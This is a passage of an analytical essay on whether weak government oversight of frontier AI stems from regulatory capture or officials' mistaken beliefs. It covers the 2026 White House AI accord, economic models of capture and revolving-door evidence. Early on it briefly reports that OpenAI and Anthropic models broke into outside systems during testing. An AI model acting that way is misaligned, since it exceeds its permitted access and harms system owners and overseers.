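# Regulatory capture or mistaken beliefs: explaining weak government oversight of frontier technology

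## The two explanations and the standard of proof for each

Regulatory capture and mistaken belief are two explanations of why a government might oversee a dangerous technology too weakly. The capture explanation is that the industry bent policy to its own advantage. The mistaken-belief explanation is that officials meant to serve the public but were wrong about the technology's risks or benefits. The argument comes up in finance, nuclear power, aviation and offshore drilling, and more recently in artificial intelligence (AI). Both explanations assume that oversight is lax, meaning that rules or enforcement fall short of a standard of the public interest that the critic has stated and can defend.

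The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a useful case because both explanations seem to fit it at first. President Trump and senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document in September 2026. According to Mint's *Trump tells AI giants to ‘self-police’*, the companies agreed to run internal controls, name an internal team to oversee them, hire outside auditors and report to a board committee. All of this is voluntary. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that there are no penalties and no duty to publish the audits. The signing followed a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into outside systems during testing.

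Much about the pact supports a suspicion of capture. The executives met with the president and left with no new legal duties. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, who paraphrased the pact as "We agree not to be regulated". But Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* collects posts in which Trump had already dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "hoax". He also expects the technology to outdo the Industrial Revolution. If he sincerely believed both things, he would have had no reason to want binding rules, whether or not anyone lobbied him.

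Both readings have problems. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory regulation with third-party audits, which is odd for a firm trying to escape rules (though AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter, treats such calls as a bid for rules that only large firms can afford). And a politician's posts are weak evidence of what he thinks in private. The accord alone can't settle which explanation is right, so each needs a strict standard of proof.

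### What counts as capture

In everyday use, "capture" covers almost any decision that pleased an industry. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a collection of essays that the two Harvard scholars edited, proposed something much narrower. Capture, for them, is the process (or the result) of directing regulation away from the public interest and toward the interests of the regulated industry. It has to happen consistently or repeatedly, it can happen in the law or in the law's application, and it has to come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To claim capture, then, a critic should supply:

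- a defeasible model of the public interest, meaning an account that other people could show to be wrong;
- evidence that policy shifted away from that public interest and toward the industry's;
- evidence that the industry acted, and meant to act, to bring the shift about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss ask the critic to name a measure of the public interest and defend it, but they don't pick one themselves. Some people would use the repeated choices of democratic majorities, and others a calculation of costs and benefits. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that statutes passed by Congress, signed by the president and upheld by the courts could serve as one practical benchmark. That works for an agency with a clear statute to depart from. It is much less useful for frontier AI, the most capable systems, because American lawmakers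 had still not agreed on the core of a bill by December 2026, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Critics of frontier AI oversight therefore have to argue from welfare or from what the public wants. In an AP-NORC poll that September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, which is suggestive but falls well short of a considered democratic choice.

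Most accusations fail the requirement of intent and action. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate attorney who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission set up by the Act could be made useful to the railroads, and that the older it got, the more it would come to see things their way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of early capture, but it proves only that one interested observer predicted capture, not that the commission went on to behave as he expected.

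A second example is the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 decision not to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, which later writers took as a textbook case of established stations shutting out competitors. According to *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of the book, Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the record and found that engineers opposed expansion because they feared interference, manufacturers because existing sets would become obsolete, and amateurs because they would lose frequencies of their own. The broadcasters were split, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion. Established stations may well have gained from the decision, but evidence that they engineered it is missing.

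This standard is very demanding, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some cases of capture. They think over-diagnosis is far more common. Even for their best candidate, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business until its abolition, they concede that proof of the industry's causal role is still lacking. Wallach takes this to mean that probably no case satisfies the definition without controversy. That seems right, but the standards are still useful because a critic who can meet two of the three can say so and identify the one that is missing.

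### Degrees and directions of capture

Capture comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence makes regulation worse than it should be but the public is still better off than with no regulation at all. It is strong when the damage is so great that the public would do better with no regulation, or with a complete replacement of the policy and the agency. Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the same book, put this as simple arithmetic. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η the smallest net benefit that makes the regulation worth having. Capture is strong when

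B − K − C < η

and weak when C is small enough to leave the net benefit above that line. To take invented numbers, suppose a safety rule brings benefits of 100 at a cost of 60, and any positive net benefit will do (η = 0). Capture that destroys 10 of the benefit is weak. Capture that destroys 50 is strong, and the rule now does more harm than good.

Whether capture is "strong" in this sense depends on whether the rule does net harm, not on how much control industry has over it. An industry could dictate every line of a rule and the capture would still be weak if the rule did some net good. Carpenter uses "strong" differently in his ProMarket article, for cases in which industry effectively writes and carries out the policy. The net-harm meaning is more useful for policy because it bears directly on whether to keep the regulation.

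Capture can also push regulation in either direction. Entry-barrier capture creates or preserves rules that protect established firms from competitors. The economists and political scientists who developed the theory in the mid-twentieth century mostly had this kind in mind. Wallach suggests a later example from the 2000s, when the tobacco company Philip Morris lobbied hard for federal regulation of tobacco, which would have made it harder for new rivals to compete. Corrosive capture weakens or removes rules, or their enforcement, and so lowers the industry's costs. As a plausible example, Carpenter and Moss cite two federal banking agencies that ruled, in the 1990s and early 2000s, that state mortgage laws did not bind the lenders they supervised.

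When capture explains lax oversight, it is nearly always corrosive capture. A firm's public request for stricter rules is some evidence against corrosive capture but very little against entry-barrier capture. Critics sometimes accuse an industry of both kinds at once. Both accusations can be true, of different rules or different firms, but each needs its own evidence.

The strong/weak scale is hard to apply when there is hardly any regulation to begin with. An ineffective scheme imposes little burden and achieves little, but it can do harm by delaying a better one. Olney suggested in 1892 that a commission whose supervision was "almost entirely nominal" would satisfy the public's demand for oversight and so protect the railroads from harsher laws. If a scheme has this effect, its net benefit can be negative, and any capture behind it would count as strong.

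### A matching standard for mistaken belief

Carpenter and Moss list mistakes among the things that can leave an industry better off without any capture, but they set no test for a mistake. This leaves a lopsided contest. If capture has to clear three hurdles and error has to clear none, then error wins by default every time the evidence of capture is incomplete. The test below is constructed here by analogy with theirs, and is not an established standard in the literature. To claim that mistaken belief explains lax oversight, a critic should show that:

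- the official actually held the belief at the time of the decision;
- the belief was wrong on the evidence then available;
- the belief drove the decision, so that the same official with a more accurate belief would have chosen stricter oversight.

Officials don't always believe what they say in public. One who acts to please donors has a strong reason to say that the technology is safe, and will say it in much the same words as a sincere official. Private records are therefore better evidence of belief than speeches, as is behaviour that goes against the official's own interests. Trump's posts show what he was willing to say publicly about AI, but they are at best preliminary evidence of what he believed.

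Whether a belief was wrong depends heavily on its exact content. The AI models that broke into outside systems in 2026 are strong evidence against the belief that AI systems reliably stay within the limits their developers set, but much weaker evidence against the far broader belief that AI won't take over the world. A person could take the break-ins into account and still doubt that AI will take over. A critic who has evidence only against the narrower belief has therefore not shown that the broader one was mistaken.

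The phrase "then available" excludes hindsight. Suppose a drilling regulator has good grounds to estimate the yearly chance of a blowout at 1 in 1,000, weighs that against the value of the oil, and approves the well. If the well blows out within a year, that doesn't by itself show that the regulator was mistaken, because events with a 1-in-1,000 chance sometimes happen. Now suppose that test results on file supported an estimate of 1 in 20, but the regulator never opened the file. The regulator has made an error even if the well never leaks. Evidence that an official could easily have obtained has to count as available, since otherwise the officials who looked at the least evidence would be the hardest to fault.

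The distinction is hard to apply to real cases, and it complicates claims of capture too. James Kwak's chapter in the book covers cultural capture, which is influence through shared identity, status and relationships. According to Wallach's summary, Kwak admits there that it is hard to know whether financial deregulation was clearly against the public interest as people could have known it at the time. Many of the decisions look tilted toward industry only in retrospect. If they were reasonable when officials made them, neither explanation applies.

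The belief must also have affected the decision. An official may be wrong about a technology but decide on other grounds, such as an order from a superior or the agency's lack of legal power to do more. And the error must be one of fact. Two officials can agree on every probability and still disagree about how much danger is worth accepting for a given amount of growth. Calling one of them mistaken is a moral criticism, which evidence about the technology cannot confirm.

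Capture and mistaken belief can both explain the same decision. The definition of capture doesn't depend on the official's state of mind, and Carpenter and Moss say that a captured legislator or agency may not be fully aware of it. If firms deliberately spread a false theory of their product's safety, and an honest regulator came to believe it and relaxed the rules, the case could pass both tests, since the industry's campaign would have worked through the regulator's false belief. But Carpenter and Moss hold this kind of claim to the same standards as any other capture claim. A change in the intellectual climate counts as capture only if it harmed the public and resulted from firms' deliberate efforts to shape that climate for private gain, and many wrong ideas spread without such efforts.

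### What else could explain it

A diagnosis of either kind has to exclude several other explanations, and discussions of capture often skip this step.

An agency may have too few staff, too little expertise or too little legal power. Nolan McCarty's chapter in the same book, as Moss and Carpenter describe it, models complex industries such as finance, where ambiguous information and a lack of expertise can prevent even the most benevolent regulator from making good policy. Such a regulator relies on the industry for information, and its decisions look friendly to the industry. It may know that it lacks expertise, in which case it holds no false belief either.

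Elected politicians may have ordered the leniency. The mine safety agency in the United States gets tougher after well-publicised accidents and then relaxes, a pattern that critics read as capture. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees had a measurable effect on enforcement over and above the influence of the industry. Their phrase for part of the pattern, which Wallach quotes, is "electorally sanctioned pro-business government". One can dislike such a government, but if voters chose it, the agency that carries out its wishes is doing roughly what agencies are supposed to do. (The firms may of course have worked on the politicians, and then the question of capture moves up a level.)

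Inertia can also explain weak oversight. American policy is hard to change because a bill must pass two legislative chambers, the president can veto it, and a minority of senators can block it with a filibuster. A gap in the law can therefore persist for years even if nobody defends it, and the delay is worse when the technology is changing quickly. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes a related problem in which governments keep stretching laws written for other industries to cover new technologies, and each patch makes the next reform harder.

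A government may also make a deliberate trade-off, accepting a known risk to stay ahead of another country. AP reports that Trump sees the AI industry as critical for global competition and as an engine of the stock market. If he has weighed the danger and judged the benefit worth it, he has made a choice of values rather than a mistake. But such choices nearly always depend on factual beliefs, which may be wrong. Trump said of AI in September that "we're leading by a lot", according to Mint. A large lead would seem to leave more room for caution, so the competitive argument needs another premise, perhaps that the lead would vanish quickly. That premise could be tested like any other belief.

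Sometimes the industry had the better argument or wanted the same thing as the public. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, his chapter of the book, complains that few studies distinguish capture from ordinary representation or from a coincidence of interests. Wallach makes the same objection to the book's chapter on comments on transport rules, arguing that its data cannot distinguish illegitimate capture from business winning arguments legitimately.

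Finally, oversight may not be lax at all, in which case there is nothing to explain. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety with the accord. Lorica (2026) offers a less partisan version in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, which considers an AI catastrophe fairly unlikely and would by default apply existing laws within each sector. Washington has also sometimes been heavy-handed. In June 2026 the Commerce Department invoked export controls against Anthropic, and the company had to cut off access to its latest models until informal talks ended the restriction within weeks. Ramzanali and Lenhart, who recount the episode, regard it as a stopgap and a poor substitute for legislation. But a government that did whatever AI companies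 want, or saw no danger in their products, probably would not have acted this way. Like their opponents, people who hold that oversight is adequate need to state a standard and defend it.

### Why the diagnosis matters

The public ends up with weak rules under either explanation, but the distinction matters because the remedies differ, and a remedy for one problem can aggravate the other. Moss and Carpenter give the example of dividing responsibility for an industry among several regulators, which some economists recommend on the theory that firms will find it harder and more expensive to collude with all of them. This is sensible if collusion is the problem, but if regulators are struggling to understand a complex industry, as McCarty describes, it leaves each regulator with less capacity and more dependent on industry insiders. Moss and Carpenter call this a case of "observational equivalence"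 because both theories predict the same visible facts, so a casual observer can't tell which is at work.

Capture and mistaken belief need different remedies. If firms get their way through campaign money and the prospect of well-paid jobs, then limits on donations and on moves between agency and industry address the cause. Those limits won't change the views of an official who never wanted a job in the industry and sincerely believes that the reactor, or the model, is safe. Better information and colleagues who are free to object might help that official. Kwak suggests academic advisory boards and independent devil's advocates inside agencies, whose job is to argue the contrary view. More briefings may not change the decisions of an official who has been bought.

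Accusations of capture also harm public argument. Wallach's sharpest complaint is that they excuse the accuser from showing why a policy is bad, because anyone who defends the policy can be dismissed as a tool of the industry. Critics can show the evidence to an official who made an honest mistake, but he is unlikely to listen if they have just called him corrupt.

Some measures are useful whether the cause is capture or mistaken beliefs. McCarty recommends that agencies in complex fields build career paths and training for their key staff that depend less on the regulated industry. Those staff would have less reason to court future employers and would be better able to notice when the industry's account of its product is wrong.

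## How self-interest and wrong theories each produce weak rules

Economists have modelled in some detail how an industry could obtain favourable rules from a government, but they have done much less work on the possibility that officials are simply wrong. Many observations are consistent with both explanations, so this section goes through each kind of model step by step to identify the observations that could distinguish a bought official from a mistaken one.

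### Models driven by interests

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler treated regulation as something an industry buys. The state can coerce people, and an industry may want to use that power to get a cash subsidy, keep out new rivals, restrict substitute products or fix prices. The seller is a political party, which needs votes and resources. The industry supplies both through campaign money, fund-raising, jobs for party workers and efforts to educate or confuse the people affected.

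Industries can buy favorable rules because most of the people who lose from those rules never look into them. Stigler estimated that oil import quotas cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 each for a population of roughly 200 million. The time a voter needed to study the quotas would soon be worth more than that, and the voter would have almost no chance of changing the policy alone. An oil company with millions at stake would have good reason to study them. Stigler thought that an informed public, voting directly on the quotas, would reject them. So even this model of self-interest depends on considerable ignorance among voters, though it assumes that politicians know what they are selling.

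Stigler's evidence was mixed. He studied the weight limits American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from railroads. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads specialised in long hauls that trucks couldn't yet compete for, and where roads were good. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern fits a contest between farmers and railroads, but Stigler included road quality because the public would worry about damage to highways, so the result also partly reflects the public interest. His statistics on occupational licensing were weaker, and he conceded that over half of the estimated effects were not significant.

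Later economists and lawyers accepted Stigler's approach more readily than his strong conclusion. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, called the economists' version of capture theory the most promising one but found significant weaknesses in the theory and the research behind it. An anniversary essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the faults of Stigler's article. Its main example is his line that industry, as a rule, acquires regulation for its own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, add that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in the article.

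Most of the favours on Stigler's list keep competitors out, but his reasoning also applies to weak safety rules. These save a firm a large and certain compliance cost, while each member of the public bears a small added risk that few will ever study. Stigler thought it pointless to preach to the members of a commission that favours the industry, because only a change in their political support and rewards would change their behaviour, but that advice is wrong if the commissioners are honestly mistaken.

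Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned Stigler's argument into algebra, and the conclusion became milder in the process. His regulator wants the largest possible majority, M:

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

Here N is the number of voters and n the number who benefit from the policy. The net probability that a beneficiary supports the regulator is f, and the net probability that a loser opposes him is h. A larger transfer to the winners raises f, but it also raises h because it puts a heavier burden on the losers. The regulator increases the transfer until one more dollar would lose him as many votes as it gains. Because the losers' opposition always loses him some votes, he chooses a smaller transfer than the winners would have chosen. Peltzman concluded that even a group that gets all the benefits of regulation gets less than a perfectly loyal agent would have obtained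 for it. He also showed that regulators can gain by favouring some consumers or taxing some producers, so they won't usually serve a single economic interest.

If the same logic holds for safety, an interest-driven regulator will often look moderate. He will refuse some of what the industry asks for and tighten the rules when an accident has angered voters. Peltzman's regulator does this purely to keep his majority, though an agency's critics and defenders both tend to treat such behaviour as a sign of independence. The model also allows for propaganda, since the winners can spend money on "voter education" that lowers h.

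Neither Stigler nor Peltzman paid much attention to what regulators know that other people don't. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, built their model around it. They describe a firm, an agency that supervises the firm, and a Congress that wants to serve the public but lacks the time and expertise to inspect the firm itself. The firm's technology may be cheap or expensive to run. A firm with cheap technology can pose as one with expensive technology and keep the difference, which economists call a rent. In Laffont and Tirole's 1988 working paper of the same name, the interaction runs as follows:

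- The agency investigates. With some probability it finds hard evidence of the firm's true costs, and otherwise it finds nothing.
- It reports to Congress. It can't forge evidence, but it can hide what it found and claim that the search failed.
- If Congress learns that the technology is cheap, the firm loses its rent. The firm is therefore willing to pay for the agency's silence.
- Congress sees this coming. It rewards the agency for producing the evidence, and it changes the firm's contract so that there is less rent to protect.

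The agency's reward for telling the truth must be at least Φ/(1 + λ), where Φ is the firm's rent and λ is the waste per unit of benefit passed to an official. Favours are wasteful because cash risks prosecution and an expensive dinner is worth less to the official than its price. Suppose the rent is 100 and each unit of benefit to the agency costs the firm 2 units (λ = 1). The firm can then offer at most 50, so a reward of 50 is enough.

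These rewards prevent bribery in the model, but the possibility of bribery still shapes both the agency's pay and the firm's contract. An investigator who finds no bribes therefore cannot conclude that the possibility of bribery had no effect.

The case without the reward is more useful for understanding oversight. Suppose that the agency finds evidence of a firm's costs half the time and that half of all firms have the cheap technology. An honest agency reports finding nothing in 50% of cases. A bought agency also reports finding nothing whenever it catches a cheap firm, which adds another 25%. Congress gets the same report in all of these cases, but one in three of the bought agency's reports of finding nothing hides evidence. The same problem arises when the agency is reporting on safety tests instead of costs. An agency that reports no danger may have found none, may never have looked,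 or may be withholding the results.

Laffont and Tirole also found that an interest group has more power when it gains from keeping Congress uninformed. An agency that can hide evidence but can't invent it can offer a group only its silence, which is useless to groups that want the evidence disclosed. This doesn't always favour industry. In one version of the model, residents who suffer from a factory's pollution also want Congress kept uninformed, because it then settles for lower output, which makes them the firm's "objective accomplices". But where disclosure would lead to stricter safety rules, the firm gains from silence.

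An official can also give way without receiving anything. In *Capture by Threat*, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2003) start with a politician whose wish for re-election guarantees good policy in all circumstances. When they add pressure groups that can harass him, he chooses good policy in only some circumstances. Honest and able leaders may choose bad policies because resisting the groups would hurt them too much. Such a leader's bank records would show no bribes, and his private estimate of the risk might be accurate.

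Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006) study threats alongside bribes in *Plata o Plomo?* (Spanish for "silver or lead"). They argue that punishment makes public office less rewarding, so fewer able people want it. This suggests that capture can lead to honest error, since an agency that able people avoid will presumably judge a complicated technology less well.

### Models with room for ideas

In all of these models, the people hold beliefs about the world, which the modellers usually supply without comment. This is Rodrik's main complaint in *When Ideas Trump Interests* (2013). A model of a self-interested official has to specify his preferences, his constraints and the actions he can choose from, and Rodrik argues that all three depend on ideas.

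An official's preferences depend on how he sees himself. He may want money, honour, a reputation for competence or the good of the country. An official who sees himself as the builder of a national industry will probably weigh a given risk differently from one who sees himself as its inspector.

The constraints a policymaker sees depend on how he thinks the world works, for example whether he expects firms to move abroad if the rules get stricter. Powerful interests also need such beliefs to win support for the rules they want. Banks stood to profit from the financial deregulation they won, but the case for it was that ordinary households and businesses would benefit. That argument was well received because many people already thought that markets could largely regulate themselves.

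Officials can choose only among the policies they can think of. An official who can think of nothing between a ban and a voluntary pledge may reluctantly choose the pledge. If somebody then suggests compulsory reporting of accidents, he may adopt it at once, although nobody's power or interests have changed. Rodrik claims that new policy ideas have this kind of independent effect. The official judged the risk correctly and still produced weak rules, so a critic who checked only his beliefs about danger would miss the cause.

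Beliefs can also survive much contrary evidence. People dismiss awkward results as flukes, and even rational people can disagree more after seeing the same news. When unemployment jumps, a Keynesian may conclude that monetary policy is too tight, while a monetarist concludes that it has been too loose and has made employers fear inflation. Similarly, one engineer may read a near miss at a power station as a warning and another as proof that the backup systems work. Leniency after an accident is therefore weak evidence of corruption.

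Mukand and Rodrik (2018), in *The Political Economy of Ideas*, add political entrepreneurs, who supply the ideas. These entrepreneurs look for stories and slogans that change people's view of what policies do ("worldview politics") or their sense of who they are ("identity politics"). The two can reinforce each other. If caution about a technology became identified with one political party, supporters of the other might come to believe the technology was safer than they had thought.

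An idea can also harm the interest groups that first spread it. For example, if a company tells investors and ministers that its product will transform the economy, some ministers might conclude that anything so powerful should require a licence.

Rodrik makes a good case that interests alone don't determine policy, but his argument doesn't measure how much ideas contribute. It is also easy to explain a weak rule by supposing that officials held whatever belief would have led them to it, so this kind of explanation needs separate evidence that they held that belief.

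### Why finding a winner proves little

Stigler had a shortcut for working out whose interest lay behind a policy. In a later note, which Carpenter and Moss quote, he told researchers to look carefully at who gains and who loses, because "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". This approach is appealing because researchers can measure a policy's effects without having to trust the purpose politicians announce.

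The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so a researcher who looks for winners, and for organisations that represent them, is virtually certain to find some. Their existence therefore doesn't distinguish captured regulations from others.

The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, illustrates the problem. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022), an account of Peltzman's later and less absolute reading of Stigler, includes it among its examples. The Act's purpose was to make banks safer, but the rules were expensive to follow and many smaller banks left the business. Applied strictly, Stigler's rule implies that Congress meant to help the large banks. Perhaps some members did, but small banks would also have closed if Congress had cared only about safety and given little thought to fixed costs.

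Carpenter and Moss discuss the American workplace safety standard for cotton dust. The economist Kip Viscusi observed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the standard once they had complied with it, and he presumed that they now valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the standard could have been stable because American institutions make any policy hard to change, or because the public supported it. They also cite a 2004 article in which Carpenter showed mathematically that Stigler's inference is invalid, using a model of a regulator who learns about products over time and responds to political pressure.

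The rule is even less helpful for explaining lax oversight. Firms save money on compliance whether an official has sold out to them, underestimated the danger or had too few inspectors, so we can't tell from the saving which of these happened.

### A worked example

The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows how complete the overlap can be. An official chooses how strict a rule should be, from s = 0 (no rule) to s = 1 (the strictest possible), so as to minimise

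pH(1 − s) + (1 + k)Cs²/2

The first term is the expected harm, where p is the probability of a disaster as the official sees it and H is the damage it would do. A stricter rule reduces this in proportion. The second term is the cost of compliance, which depends on C and climbs faster as the rule gets tighter. An honest official counts that cost once, so his k is zero. A captured official gives the industry's costs an extra weight of k. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

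s = pH/((1 + k)C)

Let H be 1,000, C be 100 and the true probability of disaster be 0.08. An honest and well-informed official chooses 0.8. An honest official who wrongly believes the probability is 0.04 chooses 40/100, or 0.4. A captured official who knows the true probability but counts the industry's costs double (k = 1) chooses 80/200, which is also 0.4. The table adds an official who is somewhat mistaken and somewhat captured, with p = 0.06 and k = 0.5.

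| Official | Strictness chosen | If he learns the true risk | If the extra weight disappears | If news raises his estimate by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest but mistaken | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Informed but captured | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Some of each | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

All three officials do the same damage. At the true risk, expected harm and compliance costs total 56 under the weak rule and 48 under the right one, so the public is worse off by 8. The industry pays 8 in compliance costs instead of 32. An observer who knew the rule, the harm and the industry's savings exactly still couldn't tell which official was in charge, because he would have only one number, s, from which to work out two unknowns, p and k.

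The officials respond differently to the two remedies. Correcting the false belief moves the mistaken official to 0.8 but leaves the captured one at 0.4, because he already knew the truth. Removing the extra weight moves the captured official to 0.8 but leaves the mistaken one at 0.4. The mixed official needs both remedies, since either one alone would leave him well short of 0.8.

The last column of the table shows that tightening the rules when the evidence changes doesn't rule out capture, though regulators are commonly defended on that ground. The captured official still cares about the harm and only counts the industry's costs too heavily, so he goes from 0.4 to 0.5, exactly as the mistaken official does. If the true risk has also risen by a quarter, to 0.10, the right answer is now 1.0, and both officials are still at half that level. Their reactions to a change in H or C wouldn't distinguish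 them either, since such a change moves both by the same proportion.

Real interventions rarely change only beliefs or only incentives. If a newspaper publishes the true risk, the mistaken official learns something, but the captured official may also tighten the rules, because angry voters have made leniency politically riskier for him (the effect that Peltzman modelled). A confidential briefing would be a better test because it would inform the official without alerting voters. Similarly, a ban on political donations might also end the dinners where an honest official heard the industry's theory of why its product was safe, so it could change his beliefs as well as everybody's incentives.

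### How much a piece of evidence is worth

A likelihood ratio gives a way to compare evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if one explanation is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the other is right. Bayes' rule then says

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that either capture or mistaken belief explains a weak rule, but not both, and that an observer initially considers them equally likely. Evidence that is 1.5 times as likely under capture as under mistaken belief raises the probability of capture to 1.5/2.5, or 60%. Evidence that is 10 times as likely under capture raises it from 50% to 10/11, or 91%. Evidence that is equally likely under both explanations should leave the observer at 50%, however striking it looks. In the worked example, the weak rule, the industry's savings and the response to news are all exactly as likely under capture as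 under mistaken belief.

Much of the evidence in public arguments is probably only slightly more likely under capture than under honest error. Suppose executives meet privately with the regulator in 60% of cases of capture and in 40% of cases of honest error, since honest regulators also need to learn about the industry. The ratio for these meetings is then 1.5. A confidential memo in which the official puts the risk at 8%, written in the same week that he told the public 4%, is much stronger evidence. If investigators would find such a memo in half of captured agencies and in one honest agency in 20, its ratio is 10. These figures are invented, and for most real evidence nobody knows the true ones. Thinking about the ratio is still useful because it makes a critic consider how often the same evidence would turn up if the rival explanation were true.

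The result also depends on the starting odds. An observer who initially put the chance of capture at 10% would raise it only to about 53% after reading the memo. Weak evidence can add up, and three separate items, each with a ratio of 1.5, raise an observer's estimate from 50% to 77%. But the ratios can be multiplied only if the items are independent, so three articles about the same dinner count as one item.

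A search that finds no payment does little to clear an agency of capture if investigators rarely uncover payments. Suppose they find one in only one in ten cases of capture, and never in cases of honest error. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, which should lower the probability of capture from 50% to about 47%.

### When interests work through beliefs

The worked example separates motives from beliefs, but an industry can also advance its interests by changing what officials believe, whether or not it intends to.

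Cultural capture, the subject of Kwak's chapter in Carpenter and Moss, is the mildest form of capture. An official more readily accepts the views of people he identifies with, admires, or sees every week. In the example, his estimate of the risk may drift from 0.08 to 0.04 without anyone paying him. His k may also rise if he starts to think of the industry's costs as costs to people he knows.

An official like this could easily mislead an investigator. He is sincere, and a ban on gifts has no effect on him, so he looks like the honest official in the table. But he may not change his mind when outside critics show him the correct figure, because he discounts what outsiders say, and this makes him look like the captured official. He might accept the same figure from an engineer he respects.

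The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for the control a group gains over a regulator by supplying so much complex technical material that the agency can't digest it. An agency that has to consider every submission may end up relying on the summaries of whoever can afford to write them. This can happen even when all the material is accurate. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency finds the evidence and hides it from Congress, whereas in information capture the agency has the evidence in its files but no time to find it. Comments to agencies on AI policy are one place to look for information capture.

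Carpenter and Moss's requirement for capture, that the industry acted "knowingly", is hard to meet in these cases. Regulators and engineers who went to the same universities may share a blind spot that no firm created. A company may file 10,000 pages because its lawyers want every argument on record in case of a lawsuit. On a strict reading, neither is capture, though the resulting rules may be just as weak. A firm that fills its submission with irrelevant studies to hide one bad result, however, clearly acts with intent.

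The same requirement largely determines whether a false belief counts as capture when an industry has paid to promote it. A company that knowingly misleads an honest regulator into relaxing the rules has captured him, even though he is also mistaken.

Suppose a company sells a reactor whose true yearly risk of a serious accident is twice what the regulator thinks. If the company's own engineers also believed the lower figure, and it paid for research in good faith, the regulator has been misled but not captured. The company influenced policy and profited, but it didn't know it was working against the public interest. Some critics will find this too generous to firms, since people easily come to believe what is profitable for them. That is a fair complaint, but if every profitable error counted as capture, the term would no longer distinguish self-interest from honest mistakes.

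Wilful ignorance falls between these cases. Suppose the company suspected a problem and cancelled the test that would have revealed it. Its managers could truthfully say they never knew the real figure. Carpenter and Moss's wording doesn't clearly cover this case, but it seems reasonable to count it as knowing action, because the managers knew enough to avoid finding out.

A regulator's sincerity therefore doesn't show that the industry acted honestly, and the best evidence of the industry's intent is probably in the company's own files. The source of the error also affects the remedy. An honest official who made his own mistake may need correcting only once, but a company that planted the mistake has a strong incentive to pay for another study, and the agency will need a way to check that study itself.

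## Officials' careers and the revolving door

The revolving door is the movement of people between government agencies and the firms those agencies oversee. Critics who suspect capture often cite it, because a well-paid job in the industry looks like a delayed payment for leniency. But a technical industry and the agency that oversees it also need people with the same expertise. Economists have therefore studied how officials who later joined an industry behaved while still in government. The results differ between agencies, and in one case between two studies of the same agency.

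### What each motive predicts

If officials trade leniency for jobs, we would expect them to be softer on the firms that later hire them. This doesn't require a deal, since officials may just avoid annoying firms they hope to join. They would presumably be as careful with every likely employer, including some that never make them an offer.

Officials who hope to sell their expertise have the opposite incentive. If law firms and banks pay for people who know the rules thoroughly, these officials can advertise themselves by bringing difficult cases and doing well in them. They should therefore be tougher than their colleagues, or at least more skilled.

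Some officials may instead have absorbed the industry's outlook. If so, their leniency should depend on their past jobs and extend even to firms that would never hire them. Such leniency could be honest error or cultural capture, depending on whether the industry deliberately cultivated the outlook.

| The official | Firms that might hire him | Firms that would never hire him | When the industry stops hiring |
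|---|---|---|---|
| Trades leniency for a job | Softer | No softer | Leniency shrinks |
| Sells expertise | Tougher or more skilled | Tougher or more skilled | Extra effort shrinks |
| Shares the industry's outlook | Softer | Softer | No change |

Officials may be lenient toward a future employer in exchange for a job or because they share the firm's outlook, so evidence of leniency alone doesn't distinguish capture from mistaken belief. Changes in the job market are more useful for telling the two apart because they alter officials' job prospects without giving them new information about the firms they oversee.

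### Patent examiners

Tabakovic and Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) provides some of the best evidence that officials favour future employers. It studies the US Patent and Trademark Office, an agency that has little to do with safety, whose examiners decide which inventions deserve a patent. The future employers are mainly law firms that file applications for inventors. After two years an examiner typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000, while one with a law degree can start at up to $160,000 in private practice.

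Tabakovic and Wollmann linked about a million patent applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiner who handled each one, the law firm that filed it and the examiner's later employer. The patent office allocates applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so examiners can't easily pick out the strong applications from a firm they like. Each examiner also handles applications from many firms, so the economists could compare how the same examiner treated a future employer and other firms, while allowing for some firms filing better applications.

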